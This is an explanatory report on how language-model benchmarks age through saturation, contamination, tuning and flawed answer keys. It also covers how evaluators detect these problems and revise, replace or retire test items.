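# Adaptive evaluation of language models: revising test questions, scoring and disclosure as models change

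## What is an adaptive evaluation, and why do fixed tests stop working?

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to write text and, increasingly, to operate other software. Developers, customers and governments use benchmarks to compare these models. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, together with rules for scoring and summarising the answers. For years the usual benchmark was fixed. A research group wrote and published the items, and every developer reported scores on them until people lost interest. An adaptive evaluation is one that its makers plan to keep changing. They replace items, tighten the scoring or alter the mix of tasks as models improve and as people use them for new kinds of work.

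Whether that trouble is worthwhile depends on how badly fixed tests degrade over time. The degradation is easier to follow using a single question as an example.

### One item, from question to leaderboard

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Vals AI, a company that tests models and publishes the results, has a web page, *GPQA Diamond*, that describes the whole process of running the test. One question describes two quantum states that last about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell them apart. The energy of a short-lived state is spread over a range, which for the shorter-lived of these two is a little under 10⁻⁶ electronvolts wide. Only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger than that.

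The model receives the question through a harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and limits under which it takes the test. Here the harness is little more than a prompt containing the question, the lettered options, an instruction to reason step by step, and fixed wording for the final answer. A second version adds five solved examples at the start and reorders the options. The right answer is therefore C in one version and D in the other, and the answer key has to change to match. Harnesses can be far more elaborate. The one for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a test of research-level mathematics, includes a Python tool that limits each run to 30 seconds and a separate tool for submitting the answer.

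The model writes out its reasoning and a last line. A grader, which can be an exact-match check, a program, a person or another language model, then decides how good the answer is. Vals AI uses a short text-matching rule that looks for the words "answer is" and a letter in brackets, so a model that ended with the correct energy but left out the letter would get no credit.

The leaderboard ranks models by their accuracy on the 198 questions, so each correct answer adds about half a percentage point to a model's score. On 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first with 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol second with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 third with 94.70%.

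### Content and design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is the items, the answer keys, the rule for matching answers to keys, and the method for reducing the results to a summary score. The design is the construct, meaning the ability or tendency the evaluator wants to measure, and the evidence that the scores measure it.

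For GPQA Diamond, the content is the 198 questions, the answer key, the text-matching rule and the percentage score. The design is the claim that answering the questions takes deep reasoning, which a web search can't replace. Expert validators answered every Diamond question correctly, while at most one in three non-experts got any given question right. These results are good evidence that the questions are hard and the answers sound, but weaker evidence that a model trained on most of the world's textbooks must reason to answer them.

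In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) similarly separate GSM8K, a well-known set of school arithmetic word problems, into a construct, a task and a metric. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match. They reviewed 445 benchmarks in this way and found that 53.4% of the papers offered some evidence that the scores measured the intended construct.

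Separating a test's design from its items is useful because an evaluator can throw out every item and keep the design, or publish the design and hide the items.

### Five ways a fixed test ages

The most familiar kind of ageing is saturation, where the best models all score near the test's maximum and the benchmark no longer separates them. On the GPQA Diamond leaderboard, first and third place are 0.75 points apart, or one and a half of the test's 198 questions (the half implies an average over more than one run). At scores near 95%, the random choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the ranking of the top three means very little. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because it is saturated.

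In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated only if the top models score close together and near the ceiling. If the scores cluster far below the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated, because the cause could be a noisy test or a limit shared by current models, and a later kind of model may spread the scores out again. On their own index, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. They also point out that saturation can be good news, because if the test was valid, the models have learned what it measures.

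Often, though, a high score is due to contamination, the presence of test items or close variants of them in a model's training data. Developers may collect web pages that include the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching notes that discuss its questions, and sometimes somebody adds the items on purpose. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and found 13.8% of them with the correct answer alongside. Those answers were available to learn, but a model may not have trained on those pages or remembered them.

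Direct evidence that a model has seen test questions is harder to get, but *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides some. The researchers gave base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the next problems in the test set, in order, with their reference solutions. It reproduced 96.3% of the items in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a misspelling of "example" in the original, and 80.1% of the items in GSM8K. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, the model's GSM8K score dropped from 91.21 to 17.21. The lower score doesn't estimate the model's ability, because it might well solve many of those problems without having seen them, but the higher score is no longer meaningful either.

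A developer can also tune a model towards a test without training on any of its items, by writing practice problems in the same style or learning what the grader rewards. The usual check is to alter the test slightly. MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, and changes their requirements or starting code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a rerun in which Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. The researchers interpret this as overfitting to familiar tasks. Some of the drop could come from the altered tasks being harder or the originals having leaked, so a gap like this justifies a closer look but doesn't reliably measure tuning.

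Developers can tune models to a benchmark without intending to cheat. Bean and colleagues explain that when a whole field works to improve on one benchmark, the techniques that survive are the ones that happen to suit it. A constant supply of new questions doesn't prevent this. On Chatbot Arena, visitors put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Truong and colleagues recount that Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest. The best of 27 scores will look good even if the versions differ only by luck. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that one model may also outrank another because it has had more exposure to that type of task.

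Mistakes that were in the test from the start also matter more as scores rise. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, give an example from SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems. Someone has 86 candies and 28 cookies, with the cookies divided equally among 14 bags, and the solver must find the number of bags of cookies. The correct answer, 14, is given in the question, but the answer key has 2.

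About 5% of GSM8K questions were found to be flawed at a time when leading models scored about 95% on the test. If five questions in every hundred have a wrong answer key, a model that scores 60% misses forty, and the key can account for at most five of those misses. For a model that scores 95%, the key could account for every miss, and a model that scores higher must be agreeing with some of the errors. Graders can also mark correct answers wrong. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab describe one that would reject "$4.00" because the key has "4". After they allowed for flawed questions on GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place.

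Finally, a test can age because people start giving models different work. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard coding benchmark, consists mostly of simple bug fixes with clearly written instructions, according to the research group Epoch AI. People now give coding agents, which are models that can read files, edit code and run commands, much longer software projects. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) built 112 tasks of that sort for *LoopsBench* because existing benchmarks centred on small, local changes or looked only at the end result. The best agent they tried, running Claude Opus 4.7, completed 25% of them. A high score on SWE-bench Verified can therefore be an accurate measure of bug fixing but a poor guide for somebody who wants a project built.

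A benchmark's name is little help in judging what it tests. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) compared 2,487 tasks from five coding benchmarks and found that every pair differed in the kinds of code change they required, even when both had the same broad label. The researchers advise teams to compare a benchmark's tasks with changes they have completed in their own work.

These problems are hard to tell apart when all you see is a score in the nineties, and a test can have several at once. GSM8K has at least three: scores near the ceiling, questions that appear in training data, and errors in the answer key. The right fix depends on the problem, since new questions won't help if the grader rejects a correct answer because it is written as "$4.00".

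### What "adaptive" can mean

People use the word for four different practices, and an argument for one of them is not automatically an argument for the rest.

The simplest approach is to replace questions over time. The evaluator retires those that have become too easy or too widely known and writes new ones of the same kind, or rotates through a hidden stock of questions. The test still measures the same construct, and the main aim is to counter contamination.

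Evaluators can instead fit the items to each model at the time of the test. In a computer-adaptive exam for people, a correct answer brings a harder question next. An evaluator can do the same with a model to avoid wasting effort on items it will certainly pass or certainly fail. The evaluator can also generate items around a model's weak points. On Dynabench, a platform from 2021, people did this by hand, writing questions until they found ones that current models got wrong. Two models may then face quite different tests, a problem that doesn't arise when everyone moves to a new set together.

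Evaluators can also keep the same test items and change the scoring. *SWE-ABS* (2026) kept all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and wrote stricter checks for 251 of them, partly by producing faulty solutions that passed the old checks and writing new checks to catch them. About a fifth of the agents' submitted solutions failed the new checks. Although the models had not changed, the top five agents lost 14.56 percentage points on average, and all of the top thirty changed rank.

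The fourth practice is to change the mix of tasks. Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines several benchmarks into indices, recently replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its general and coding indices, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. DeepSWE has 113 long tasks written from scratch, and Epoch AI notes that its graders check what the software does without requiring a particular implementation. Such a swap responds to changes in people's work, but it also changes what the index measures, even though the index keeps its name.

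### The revision cycle and its two tensions

The practices share a cycle in which evaluators monitor the test, decide whether it needs changing, change it, score the models again and document what happened. Akhtar and colleagues want evaluators to monitor whether a benchmark still distinguishes between models, and to set the criteria for revising or retiring it while designing it. Setting them early would also make it harder to change the criteria after seeing which models are ahead.

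Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, recently went through most of the cycle. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were correct, but decided to have people check them all before it released new scores on a corrected set. On 12 June, it released a second version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, recorded the counts in a dated changelog, and kept the first version available. An evaluator can also retire a test instead of correcting it, as Vals AI did with GPQA Diamond, leaving the old results up.

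One tension in adaptive evaluation is between keeping questions fresh and keeping scores comparable. If a model scores 70% on the spring questions and its successor scores 75% on the autumn ones, the successor may be better or the autumn questions may be easier, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Truong and colleagues note that a benchmark with a changing, hidden set of questions may even give the same model different scores at different times. They count that unpredictability as a defence against gaming, but it adds noise for anyone trying to track progress.

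The other trade-off is between secrecy and outside checking. Published items end up in training data. A private test set, whose items the evaluator does not publish, is safer but can still leak, because testing a commercial model usually means sending it the questions, and the company that runs it can keep a copy. But outsiders cannot correct errors in questions they cannot read. Vendrow and colleagues could find the wrong answer about the cookies because SVAMP is public. With FrontierMath, outsiders can see how many problems Epoch AI corrected, but they must largely trust it on the corrections themselves. OpenAI, whose models are evaluated on such tests, supports the project.

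Making two versions of a test comparable can increase the risk that models have already trained on some of the questions. The simplest way to compare the versions is to carry some old questions over into the new one, and the old questions have had the most time to end up in training data.

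## How can one tell that a test needs revising?

Every change to a test makes new scores harder to compare with old ones, so an evaluator needs evidence that the test has stopped working before changing it. A leaderboard can show that a test no longer separates the best models. To find out whether those models have seen the questions, an evaluator usually needs new questions or a close look at what the models write.

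### Measuring saturation from a leaderboard

Akhtar and colleagues calculate their saturation index from the top five scores on a leaderboard and the number of items in the test. The index compares the gap between the first and fifth models' scores with the gap that chance could easily produce. For example, if the best model scores 0.92 and the fifth-best scores 0.88 on a test of 400 items, the gap to compare is 0.04.

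1. Replace the number of items, n, with a smaller "effective" number, n^0.5. Here that is 20.
2. Work out the standard error of the difference between the first score, s₁, and the fifth, s₅. This is √[s₁(1 − s₁)/20 + s₅(1 − s₅)/20], or 0.095.
3. Divide the gap by the standard error to get the normalised range, R = 0.04/0.095 = 0.42.
4. Convert R into the index, S = exp(−R²) = 0.84.

S is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. The researchers label values below 0.01 very low, up to 0.3 low, up to 0.7 moderate, up to 0.9 high, and anything above that very high. The example therefore has high saturation.

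The first step is unusual, because a standard error normally uses every item. The tests in the study ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the ordinary formula the largest would almost never count as saturated. Taking the square root is a compromise meant to prevent this and has no basis in sampling theory. It also changes the result greatly, since using all 400 items would lower the standard error to 0.021, raise R to 1.89 and reduce S to 0.03, which is low. In general, counting every item replaces S with S^√n.

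The researchers checked how much their results depended on this choice by repeating the calculation with every item counted. Only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same bin. Most of the others moved to a neighbouring bin, and the benchmarks' order changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index is therefore better for ranking tests by saturation than for labelling any one of them. The table gives the published values for five benchmarks, and its last column gives the values with every item counted.

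| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth, in points | S as published | S with every item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench (mixed, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
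| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

The labels don't suit the ordinary standard error either. With it, MATH-500 would be labelled "low" saturation, even though its top five models all score between 98.2% and 99.2%. The usual 95% standard, which the researchers also use, treats two models as indistinguishable if R is below 1.96, which means S is above about 0.02. An evaluator judging a single test can skip the labels, calculate R using every item and compare it with 1.96. The result is approximate because the formula treats the two scores as independent, although the models answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question can usually detect smaller differences.

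Some cases are clear whichever formula one uses. For the top three models on GPQA Diamond, the science test that Vals AI has stopped running, S is 0.99 with the square root and 0.89 with all 198 questions.

### What the 60 benchmarks had in common

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only tests that had public documentation, a clear scoring procedure, recent leaderboard data and appearances in at least five reports. They then added some tests, such as multilingual ones, to fill gaps. Twenty-nine of the final 60 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had at least 0.9.

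Older tests were somewhat more saturated. The share with high or very high saturation was 42.9% among tests less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Age was a more consistent predictor in a regression that also included test size, format, popularity and other properties. Citation counts did little to predict saturation once age was accounted for, and tests with open-ended answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones.

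Larger tests had lower saturation. More items make it easier to tell close models apart, but part of this result comes from how the index is calculated, because a larger n shrinks the standard error and lowers S even if the scores stay the same.

The evidence that expert curation slows saturation is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and a few, such as BIG-Bench Hard, still distinguished between models after years of use. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and with only 60 benchmarks it is hard to separate the effect of curation from that of age. The expert-curated ones may be less saturated because their questions are harder, or because models have had less time to catch up with them.

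### Stagnation and mastery

LiveBench has the highest index in the table, yet its best models score only about 79%. The formula doesn't include the distance to a perfect score, so the evaluator has to check that separately. Akhtar and colleagues class LiveBench as stagnated, meaning that the models' scores are close together but still short of perfect. In their conference slides, they cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as a test that stagnated until a new kind of model made progress on it. Retiring a stagnated test would discard a useful one. It makes more sense to look for a faulty grader or add items, and then wait for new models.

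Four things would support the conclusion that models scoring near the maximum have mastered the task: the test measures what it is supposed to, most of the remaining errors come from faulty questions, the scores hold up on new questions, and the questions cover the difficult parts of the task. Akhtar and colleagues consider saturation most dangerous on a test with known flaws, because people may then believe that a question about a model's abilities is settled.

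A test can also be saturated for some models and still useful for others. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or MATH-500, the tests on which Indian models do best. Developers may drop a test because it is saturated, to save money or to avoid an unflattering comparison, so a missing score is not evidence of saturation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that descriptions of saturation specify the group of models, the date and the procedure used.

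### Testing for contamination with a private twin

A high score on a public test doesn't show whether a model solved the questions or remembered them. One way to check is to write a matching test, keep it private, and compare the model's scores on the two. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) expresses the difference as an inflation gap, the model's public score minus its private score.

In the best-known example, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) compared GSM8K with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems written without help from language models. They matched the two sets on number of steps and size of answers, then checked that they were equally hard. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.83% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people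 solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models trained only on data from before GSM8K came out in 2021 also did about equally well on both sets.

In the paper's final version, models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, which scored 6% lower, solved more than half of the new problems.

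The researchers then asked whether memorised questions explained the drops. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfitted models was not especially likely to reproduce the questions. It may have picked up the style of the solutions from similar training data, or its developers may have chosen the version that did best on the test. An inflation gap therefore shows that a public score is too high but does not identify the cause.

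The twin must also closely match the original test, or the gap in scores may only reflect a difference in difficulty. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) describes a twin of part of TruthfulQA that had to pass four statistical tests of similarity before the researchers used it on 20 models. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* puts the largest gap at 16 percentage points. Passing such tests is reassuring only if the question sets are large enough for the tests to detect a mismatch.

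A twin test can also become outdated. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k, the twin of GSM8K, by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95% on it. The problems are now public on Scale AI's *gsm1k* page, so a developer could have trained a newer model on both tests.

For agents, there is sometimes more direct evidence that a test has leaked. A task in Terminal-Bench, a test of work on the command line, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without giving any vocal ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro was prompted to list the task's instructions, its list included all four ranges that the hidden grading program checks. During ordinary attempts, an automatic judge found possible hidden rules in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. This kind of check needs no second test,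 but a model can benefit from leaked items without reciting them. For example, none of the four base models in the study recited a complete MATH-500 item, which doesn't prove that they had never seen one.

### Comparing scores before and after the training cutoff

A method that takes less work is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training data cutoff. Questions from after the cutoff cannot have been in the training data, so if the model does much better on the older ones, it may have seen them in training.

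This works best when the passage of time reveals the answer, as in forecasting. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that models were more accurate on events resolved before their cutoff, by 0.05 (GPT-5.4 Mini) to 0.26 (Claude Sonnet). The ranking of models on all 208 questions correlated at only 0.53 with the ranking on a clean set of 94, so the full set would have misled anyone choosing a forecasting model.

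In other subjects, the comparison is easily distorted because newer questions may be harder or easier than older ones, and there may be very few of them. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), where agents try to rediscover published findings, an agent using o4-mini did worse on easy tasks from after its cutoff than on earlier ones, but better on medium and hard tasks. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on later items as on earlier ones, but GPT-5.4 had only three later items.

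The wording of the questions can also hide a drop in scores on material published after a model's cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers spread over 26 months. Eight models scored an average of 2.19 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. But when the researchers deleted words from the abstracts of papers in the same collection and asked models to fill them in, scores were generally lower for the later papers. When they reworded problems from LiveCodeBench without changing the solutions, the drop that others had reported for GPT-4 and GPT-4o was no longer clear.

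A follow-up test used a model with public training data and 40 papers known to be in that data. A method that traces answers back to training documents ranked the right paper first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions, but for only 17.5% of the questions written by a language model. So a drop in scores after the training cutoff is a good reason to investigate, but seeing no drop is weak evidence that a test is uncontaminated.

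The timing of a contamination check also matters. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compared small models that had trained on test items with models that had not. The contaminated models' advantage disappeared as training continued on other data but returned after fine-tuning, usually to more than 2%. An evaluator who checks only the base model could therefore miss inflated scores in the finished model.

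### Combining the signs into a health score

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, tried to rate tests on more than saturation. They collected scores on 158 benchmarks from developers' reports on 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026, and gave each benchmark three ratings between 0 and 1.

- Discrimination combines the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range with the spread between the 10th and 90th percentiles.
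- Anti-saturation is mostly the room left above the average score, with stronger models counting for more. A fifth of it comes from projecting the recent trend 30 days ahead.
- Impact measures how many of the models report the benchmark, again giving stronger models more weight.

Each model's strength is estimated from its results on all the other benchmarks to avoid circular reasoning. The final index is a weighted average of three components, with weights of 32.63%, 35.74% and 31.63%. Humanity's Last Exam ranked first with 0.685, while MMLU ranked 126th with 0.250 and GSM8K 140th with 0.220.

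The combined score can hide the problem an evaluator is looking for. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, ranked 16th despite an anti-saturation score of 0.115, because 61 models reported it and their scores varied widely. A test's popularity makes its condition more important but doesn't improve it. The 2% rule is also too lenient when scores are near the maximum. If every model scores between 98% and 99%, a difference of 0.02 percentage points counts as real, which is a tenth of a question on a 500-item test. The three separate scores are more useful than the total for deciding what to repair.

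### What a saturated test can still tell

Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping saturated tests as basic sanity checks. A new model that scores 70% on GSM8K probably has a fault somewhere, perhaps in its harness. Some tests are too easy even for this purpose, such as SNIPS, in which a model sorts smart-home requests into seven types. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), BLOOM-7B scored 91.4% on SNIPS despite being one of the weaker models overall, so passing it rules out very little.

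Models' written solutions may contain more information than their scores. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers took questions that the three strongest models of one half-year had all answered correctly, and collected correct solutions to them from the next half-year's models. A language model compared these solutions in pairs with those of older models, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how well the new models would do on harder questions. Their error was 5.3 times smaller than if they had assumed each new model was as good as the average older one.

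That assumption is easy to beat, since new models are usually better than the old average. The method also failed at an important moment, when it underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025. In mathematics and science, it did no better than the simple assumption in four of the ten periods tested. The method works less well without the model's reasoning, which companies often withhold. For now, comparing solutions could help an evaluator in the months before a harder test is ready, but it can't replace that test.

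### When to revise and when to retire

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, list seven reasons to update or retire a test: saturation, contamination, unbalanced answers, many labelling errors, an obsolete task, assumptions that no longer hold, and terms whose meaning has changed. They favour repairing a test when particular items are faulty and retiring it when the task itself no longer serves a purpose. In either case, they want a notice where the test first appeared and a public report explaining how to interpret old scores. They leave others to set the numerical thresholds.

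One option is to automate the decision. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a scheme that gives a benchmark less weight as the gaps between recent top models shrink. This saves work, but a rule based only on gaps would also reduce the weight of a hard test on which progress had merely stalled. A person should check why the gaps shrank before acting, and the following rules would be a reasonable start.

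| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| R is below 1.96 with every item counted, at two reviews in a row, and scores are near the ceiling | Stop using the test to rank the best models. Keep it as a basic check, and write harder items if the ability still matters. |
| R is below 1.96, but scores are well below the ceiling | Check the grader and harness, and add items. Don't retire the test yet. |
| Public scores exceed those on a matched new set by more than the margin of error, or a model recites hidden material | Replace the exposed items and publish both scores. |
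| Faulty items could explain most of the best model's misses | Correct the items and score the models again before drawing conclusions. |
| The tasks no longer resemble the work that people give to models | Change the mix of tasks, or retire the test. |

Waiting for a second review guards against retiring a test just before a new model pulls ahead. Researchers can still change a threshold set in advance once they have the results. The plan for *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, set a threshold of 90% before any model had taken the test. Models would clear it only if the whole confidence interval around the leading model's score was above 90%. *AusClinBench* raised the threshold to 95% after the results were known, and disclosed the change. With one answer to each of the 142 questions and a 95% confidence interval, a model could miss up to seven questions and pass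 under the original rule, but only two under the new one.

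## Where can fresh test questions come from?

Evaluators who retire exposed or worn-out questions need replacements that no model has trained on. They can draw questions from newly published material, ask people to write ones that current models get wrong, or use ones that nobody has answered. Language models can also write questions, but this has its own problems. All of these questions stay new only for a while, and some ways of finding them distort the comparison between models.

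### Newly published material

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best-known test built from recent publications. It combines frequently updated questions with answers that a program can check, so no person or language model has to judge them. According to the benchmark directory Steel.dev, the questions draw on recent mathematics competitions, research preprints, news articles and film synopses. In one task, the model must put the shuffled sentences of a synopsis back in order, with the original text as the answer key.

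The plan was to replace about a sixth of the questions every month, which would renew the whole test in six months. The share of the test a model could have seen depends on k, the number of updates since its training cutoff. If the organisers always retire the oldest questions, the share that predates the cutoff is 1 − k/6, which reaches zero after six updates. If they retire questions regardless of age, perhaps because some have become too easy, the expected share is about (5/6)^k, which shrinks with each update but never reaches zero.

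| Updates since the training cutoff | Share predating the cutoff, oldest retired first | Share predating the cutoff, retired regardless of age |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 3 | 50% | 58% |
| 6 | 0% | 33% |
| 12 | 0% | 11% |

These are upper limits on what a model could have trained on. LiveBench also keeps its newest questions private for a time, so a model whose training cutoff fell within that period could not have trained on them.

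The calculation counts updates rather than months because LiveBench has not been updated every month. Its releases of 31 August and 25 November 2024 were almost three months apart, and Steel.dev describes the updates as monthly but lists 25 April 2025 as the latest release at the time of writing. If a sixth of the test changed every three months, about two-thirds of it could predate a model's training cutoff of six months ago.

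Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page explains that each release has a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules, so scores from the same release are comparable. Readers therefore need to know a score's release date before comparing it with another. Inspect Evals' *LiveBench* software lets users choose a release by date. Its maintainers warn that a new type of task could break their scoring code, so frequent updates create work for everyone who runs the test.

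LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, keeps its old problems and records when each was published, so an evaluator can score a model only on problems published after the model's training cutoff. This works only as long as new problems are added. As of 10 July 2026, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the latest public release had 1,055 problems, published between May 2023 and April 2025. A model with a 2026 cutoff could have seen any of them in training.

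Research papers are a steadier supply, because thousands appear every month and a program can turn them into questions. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes ArxivRollBench, which uses new papers to make a fresh set of questions every six months. Each question is a multiple-choice task based on a passage from a paper. The model has to put shuffled sentences back in order, choose the sentences that fill the gaps, or pick the true continuation from four options. The researchers use each set for one round of testing, then publish it so that others can check the results, and mark it as expired.

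To see how much the random choice of passages mattered, they generated the computer science questions 32 times from the same papers. Across the 32 sets, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Model rankings on the three tasks had correlations of between 0.61 and 0.76 with the ranking on Chatbot Arena. This suggests that scores on the tasks are related to general quality, but the correlations are weak evidence that high-scoring models understand the science.

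Liang and colleagues also calculate a "rugged score" from the gap between a model's results on public tests and on ArxivRollBench. For one pair of tests, they divide the gap by the average of the two results and treat a high value as a sign of contamination or overfitting. A model that got 80% on a public mathematics test and 40% on the new one would have a value of 0.67. But the two tests share only a subject and were not matched for difficulty the way GSM1k was, so a gap may only mean that reordering sentences from a mathematics paper is harder than the public test.

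It's also possible to do without questions altogether. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, measure how well base models predict newly published text. At each point in the text, a base model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of p, that token costs −log₂ p bits. A token with an even chance costs one bit, and one with a chance of one in eight costs three. The total, B, is the length of the file into which a compression program could pack the text by using the model's predictions. The compression rate is

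CR = 100 × B / (8 × number of bytes in the text).

A lower compression rate is better. A news item of 1,000 bytes takes up 8,000 bits, so a model that needs 600 bits to encode it has a compression rate of 7.5%. Dividing by the item's size in bytes puts models on a common scale even if they split text into different tokens.

For July 2026, the researchers collected 7,000 texts in 14 categories and tested 80 models. Gemma-4-31B had the best average compression rate, 6.00% (lower is better), with results from 3.16% on C++ code to 9.17% on English fiction. Models with lower compression rates on scientific papers and code also tended to score higher on MMLU (a rank correlation of −0.88). But the 80 models varied greatly in size, and larger models generally do better on both measures, so the correlation is less helpful for choosing between two models of the same size.

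This method needs no answer key and avoids disputes over whether an answer is correct. But it requires the model's probabilities, and it can't measure how well a finished assistant follows instructions or completes a project.

### Why a recent date is not enough

Tan and colleagues don't guarantee that the texts in their test were absent from training, despite the test's name. Developers may give incomplete information about their training cutoffs, and a model may have seen an earlier copy of the same content. A new code file can include functions that are years old, and a journal article may have been online as a preprint for months. Developers also continue to train models after the main training run, sometimes on newer data.

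A new test question may already have a published answer. SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts that Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead done a useful literature search, finding solutions in published papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom had listed the problems as open on his website because he didn't know of those papers.

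Evaluators can reduce the risk by searching for earlier copies of the answer as well as the question, and by running the test without web access soon after the material appears. Tan and colleagues will still have to collect new texts once the July ones are in the training data of later models.

### Questions written to defeat a model

An evaluator can ask people to look for a model's mistakes instead of waiting for someone to publish suitable material. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built a website, Dynabench, where people did this in repeated rounds. It began with four language tasks, including answering questions about a passage and recognising hate speech.

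1. A person writes an example that they think a current model will get wrong, and the model answers at once.
2. If the model's answer differs from the writer's, other people check whether the writer is right.
3. The confirmed failures become a new round of training and test data.
4. Developers train a stronger model, partly on those failures, and it becomes the next target.

The test gets harder as the models improve, so it should never saturate. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2023) studied mathematically whether the models keep improving. In their basic set-up, all the questions come from one fixed population. Developers train a model, people collect questions that it gets wrong, and developers train the next model on a mixture of the original questions and all the failures so far. Each model may make mistakes on a small share, ε, of the mixture it trains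 on. At the end, the models can vote on each answer.

They proved that the first rounds help a great deal but that progress can stall after three. Suppose ε is 1%, so the first model fails on 1% of ordinary questions. The second model trains on a mixture of half ordinary questions and half questions the first model failed. It is wrong on at most 1% of this mixture, and therefore on at most 2% of the first model's failures, so both models are wrong on at most 0.02% of ordinary questions. A third model trains on equal parts of ordinary questions, the first model's failures and the second's. By the same arithmetic, a majority vote of the three is wrong on at most 0.11% of ordinary questions.

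Suppose that one awkward kind of question makes up 1 in 20,000 of the population. It is then only 1 in 200 of the failures of a model with a 1% error rate. The next model can miss all of these questions, make its other mistakes on different questions, and stay within its 1% allowance. This can happen in every later round, and voting can't correct an answer that all the models get wrong. Mislabelled questions weaken the guarantees further.

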